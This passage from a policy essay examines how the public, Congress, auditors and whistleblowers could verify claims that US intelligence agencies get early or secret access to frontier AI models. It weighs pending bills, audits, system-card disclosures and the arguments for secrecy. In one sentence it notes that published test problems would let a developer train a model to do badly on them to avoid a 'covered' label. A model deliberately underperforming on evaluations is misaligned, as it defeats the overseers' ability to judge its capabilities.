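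| 5 | Delivery records for model weights | A version stronger than any announced | Nothing, since the list might be incomplete | Developers, agencies, cloud suppliers | Classification, and outsiders not knowing what to request |

The framework's text would show who is allowed to take part in a review, but not who did. Fortune (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sent in edits to a draft, so the text might become public without a ruling in Protect Democracy's lawsuit.

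A contract clause limiting the NSA to testing would be good evidence against claim 3, but it wouldn't settle the claim, because the agency could break the contract.

### Reports to the intelligence committees

By law, the agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of their activities. Some members may therefore already know whether claims 2, 3 and 4 are true. They can't simply announce what they know, but a committee can investigate in secret and publish an unclassified summary, as the Senate committee did for the DES cipher in 1978.

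A pending bill would make such reports regular. Section 705 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the Director of National Intelligence to tell the committees about every six months which "novel" uses of AI the agencies are considering for the coming year. Each report would describe the proposed use, its risks, any tests, and the hardware and software it needs.

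The committees would learn a good deal from these reports, but perhaps not about early access. A use is novel if it is missing from an agency's inventory of AI uses, breaks a restriction in that inventory, or counts as high-impact. If the NSA's inventory already includes searching software for flaws, officials could argue that replacing L3 with an unreleased L4 is not a novel use. The reports would also be entirely classified.

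Section 702 of the same bill offers a better format. It calls for a report on how intelligence agencies use AI in choosing targets for lethal strikes, including which tools they use and for what. That report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. Congress could apply the format to section 705 and add the date the agency first had each model and the date the public did. The committees could then settle claim 3. To settle claim 4, they would also need the dates private companies got each model.

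The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July. The bill would ban concealing financial information from the committees, which would cover money spent on a secret model (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). It would also significantly increase funding for the agencies' access to frontier models. Its public text gives no details of the funding, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The committee sees classified budgets and evidently thought the agencies needed more access, which counts slightly against claim 4.

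The defence bills would provide less evidence. LawAI, which tracks AI legislation, reports that the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard way of assessing the models the Pentagon uses and a steering committee on advanced AI. Those assessments could produce useful internal records, but LawAI's summary mentions no public list of models. LawAI describes the 2027 drafts as covering autonomous weapons, procurement and adversaries' AI.

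*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had passed their versions of the 2027 defence bill by mid-October. A month later, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) reported that the bill's future was still uncertain. This matters for the intelligence bill too, because Congress has often passed it as part of the defence act. Any bill that isn't law when the new Congress begins in January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

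Congress can also ask for information without passing a new law. In the U.S. Senate letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators gave the administration 30 days to explain the role of the NSA and other agencies in evaluating models, in an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary. They asked who evaluates models and makes decisions, but not which agencies had used an unreleased model or when. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators were still pressing officials about the framework on 6 October, in a letter about industry influence.

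Such letters will carry more weight from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House among the subjects that incoming chairs have promised to investigate. A subpoena for the dates on which a developer gave agencies access to its models could be especially useful, because FOIA's exemptions don't apply to Congress.

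### Audits, delayed release and yearly counts

The NSA's inspector general can read classified files and publishes unclassified summaries of some findings. For every frontier model released in 2026, the inspector general could check whether any part of the agency had it before the public and whether anyone used it for more than testing. The public summary could give a total for each without naming a model or a target. The House bill would give the inspector general for the whole intelligence community law enforcement powers, but the committee's summary doesn't mention such an audit.

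The Government Accountability Office could compare several agencies, which no single agency's inspector general can easily do. But it can't sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence, so it would need the agencies' cooperation or strong support from the committees.

Outside experts with security clearances could check some of the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard for dangerous models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the benchmark, because they already have cleared staff and secure buildings. The same centres could also compare the NSA's access logs with public release dates, though the proposal doesn't cover this.

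The government could also release the records after a delay. It normally declassifies records after 25 years, with broad exceptions for intelligence sources and methods. That is far too long when a model is obsolete within two years. If the NSA had to publish its first-access date for L4 two years after L4 went on sale, foreign governments would learn little about its current tools.

No bill sets such a deadline. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Section 307 of the Senate bill would require an agency to notify the committees and the National Archives when it declassifies something because the public interest outweighs the need for secrecy. The agency would still decide whether to declassify anything.

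Each year, the Director of National Intelligence publishes how many foreign targets the agencies had under the law behind PRISM, without naming any of them. The director also discloses the total budget request for national intelligence, which was $81.9 billion for fiscal 2027. A similar yearly report could give the number of unreleased models that intelligence agencies tested, the number they used in operations, and the longest lead time.

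This is harder for AI because so few companies build frontier models that a total of one might identify the supplier. Companies that report secret surveillance orders avoid a similar problem by using ranges that start at zero, such as 0–499. For AI models, a range such as 0–4 would hide whether the number is zero, which is the most important fact. Publishing an exact figure after two years would be more useful. The AI provisions of the Senate bill include no yearly count, and the House committee's summary mentions none.

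### A standard line in system cards

A developer could add one line to every system card, listing each government body that had the model before release, when it got access, and whether that was for testing or operations. For L4, the line might list CAISI from 12 March for testing and the NSA from 20 April for operations. Every card would need the line, even if the answer was "none", so that readers wouldn't take a missing line to mean "none". If Larkfield couldn't legally name the NSA, it might still get permission to write "one intelligence agency".

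Neither current law nor the proposals described here would require developers to name their government users. Anthropic's draft bill comes closest, since it would make developers publish reports on new models and submit to regular outside evaluation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) mentions no duty to name government users.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. The regulator would then have a dated file on each model, though the file might not record what an intelligence agency did with the model.

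Much of this information would go only to the government. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would exempt developers' assessment reports from FOIA, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The Senate intelligence bill would do the same for information that companies share in a new programme on foreign threats to AI. If these bills passed, the government would have more records, but journalists could find it harder to get them.

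The Senate bill's plan for an NSA test-bed is more promising. Section 704 would let university and company researchers test unreleased models there, if the developers agree, and would restrict publication only as needed to protect classified or proprietary information. A published paper from the test-bed could show that the NSA had hosted a particular model before release, which would help settle claim 2.

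### Insiders

Most of the secrets in earlier cases came out because someone involved talked. An NSA employee can lawfully take an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a violation of law, to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees. The law forbids reprisals for this, but it doesn't protect an employee who gives classified information to a newspaper. Someone who discloses secrets about intercepted communications can go to prison for up to ten years.

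The Senate bill would make lawful whistleblowing a little faster and safer. Inspectors general would have seven days to give security guidance to a whistleblower who wants to contact the committees. An agency would also have to tell the committees if it referred a current or former employee for criminal prosecution, which might discourage retaliation.

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report wrongdoing, and an intelligence agency doesn't break the law just by using a model early. An analyst who thinks the public should know that the NSA had L4 in March may have no qualifying complaint. The analyst would have a stronger complaint if the agency had used L4 on Americans' messages without authority, or had lied to Congress about it.

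The same gap exists at AI companies. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, which would not cover reporting a lawful contract with the NSA. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft Act also includes whistleblower protections. Anthropic's draft includes them too. Under any of these measures, an employee with a security clearance would still be bound by it unless Congress created a specific exception.

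Recent dismissals at OpenAI may discourage people from talking. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates models. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

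Whichever account of the dismissals is right, OpenAI's staff have learned that they can be fired for sharing sensitive information with an outsider. Revealing when the NSA first used a model would mean sharing that kind of information. The three researchers also wrote that they feared messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Silence from OpenAI's staff after October is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that there is nothing to report.

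### Statements that no secret order has arrived

Some technology companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret government order. If a company receives an order that it is forbidden to mention, it can stop publishing the statement, and readers may guess why. Reddit included such a statement in its transparency report for 2014 and left it out of the next one.

A company's statement that it has received no secret order doesn't rule out voluntary cooperation. Larkfield could lend L4 to the NSA in March under an ordinary agreement and still truthfully say it had received no such order. Executive Order 14409's framework is also voluntary, so a developer could submit every model under it without receiving an order.

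A regular statement that no intelligence agency has had early access would work better. But companies have little reason to start making one, because dropping it later would reveal that an agency had been given early access. They avoid denials about single models for the same reason.

### Why claim 5 is hardest to refute

To refute claim 5, someone would have to show that no model or version an agency holds is more capable than the publicly disclosed models. A list of the agency's models wouldn't be enough, because it could be incomplete. Even an honest official might not know about a missing model without access to the relevant classified compartment.

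Evidence about computing resources could still rule out part of the claim. Suppose Larkfield owns 100,000 chips, which gives it 876 million chip-hours a year, and training a model like L5 takes 200 million. If auditors trace 97% of the year's chip-hours to known work, about 26 million remain unexplained. That is too few to train a second L5 in secret, unless Larkfield has found a much more efficient method or rented other machines. But adapting L4 to hack better might take only one million, so the auditors couldn't rule out a secret version of a known model.

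The developers may soon have auditors who could do this. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The chief executives had already signed an accord with Trump in September that included outside audits, but it is voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The auditors are being hired to check safety, so someone would have to ask them to account for the chips as well, and they would need clearances to see any classified work.

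A cleared auditor could also check the agencies' side by comparing the chips in their isolated clouds with the models those clouds are supposed to be running, since a stronger model would need chips to run on. The chip shortage of May 2026 already suggests that those clouds had little spare capacity.

Suppose someone gives claim 5 a 10% chance, and then both audits find nothing. If there was a 30% chance of that result with a secret model or version in use, and a 95% chance without one, the probability of claim 5 would fall to about 3%. It could fall further if senior executives at each developer swore that they had supplied no such version, but it wouldn't reach zero.

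### The case for continued secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that foreign governments would use the information. If Chinese officials learned that the NSA had L4 from 10 March, they would know which date to start from when searching their records for intrusions. They could also run L4 on their own systems to find the flaws the NSA had probably found. Even if each entry were harmless alone, a list of models and dates might reveal how quickly the agency adopts new tools and which companies it relies on.

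This is a strong reason to keep current operations secret, especially targets and methods. It is a weaker reason to withhold the number of models an agency tested, or a date that would be published two years later. Foreign intelligence services already have good reason to assume that the NSA gets strong models early, and they can read the news reports about Mythos.

Settling the five claims doesn't require publishing any test problems, which matters because officials also argue that the tests themselves contain secrets. The White House made this argument when Protect Democracy sued, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Publishing the hacking problems would let a developer train a model to do badly on them to avoid the "covered" label.

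The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) called for the release of the framework in a letter to Trump on 9 September. The letter's co-signers ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might withhold parts for national security, but argued that it must publish the standards, structure and operational details. They also warned that sharing the rules with only the largest companies disadvantages smaller developers.

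A more practical worry is that publicity would lead companies with foreign customers to stop cooperating, and the government would then find dangerous abilities later. This could well happen with some companies, but the customers have a legitimate interest in knowing whether intelligence agencies get early access, since they are deciding whether to trust the model with their data. A disclosure rule that applied to every developer would keep any one of them from gaining an advantage by staying silent.

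Secrecy also has commercial costs. The five senators argued in August that customers who can't predict when Washington will restrict a model may turn to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the US government forced Anthropic's models offline in June. That example concerns unpredictable restrictions more than intelligence agencies' access, so it is a stronger argument for publishing the review rules than for publishing the dates of the NSA's access.

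The government has good reason to withhold the logs of a hacking operation, perhaps for decades, but far less reason to withhold the framework's rules or a yearly count of the unreleased models that intelligence agencies tested. The case for withholding access dates falls in between. They could be published after a delay, and a cleared auditor could check them in the meantime.
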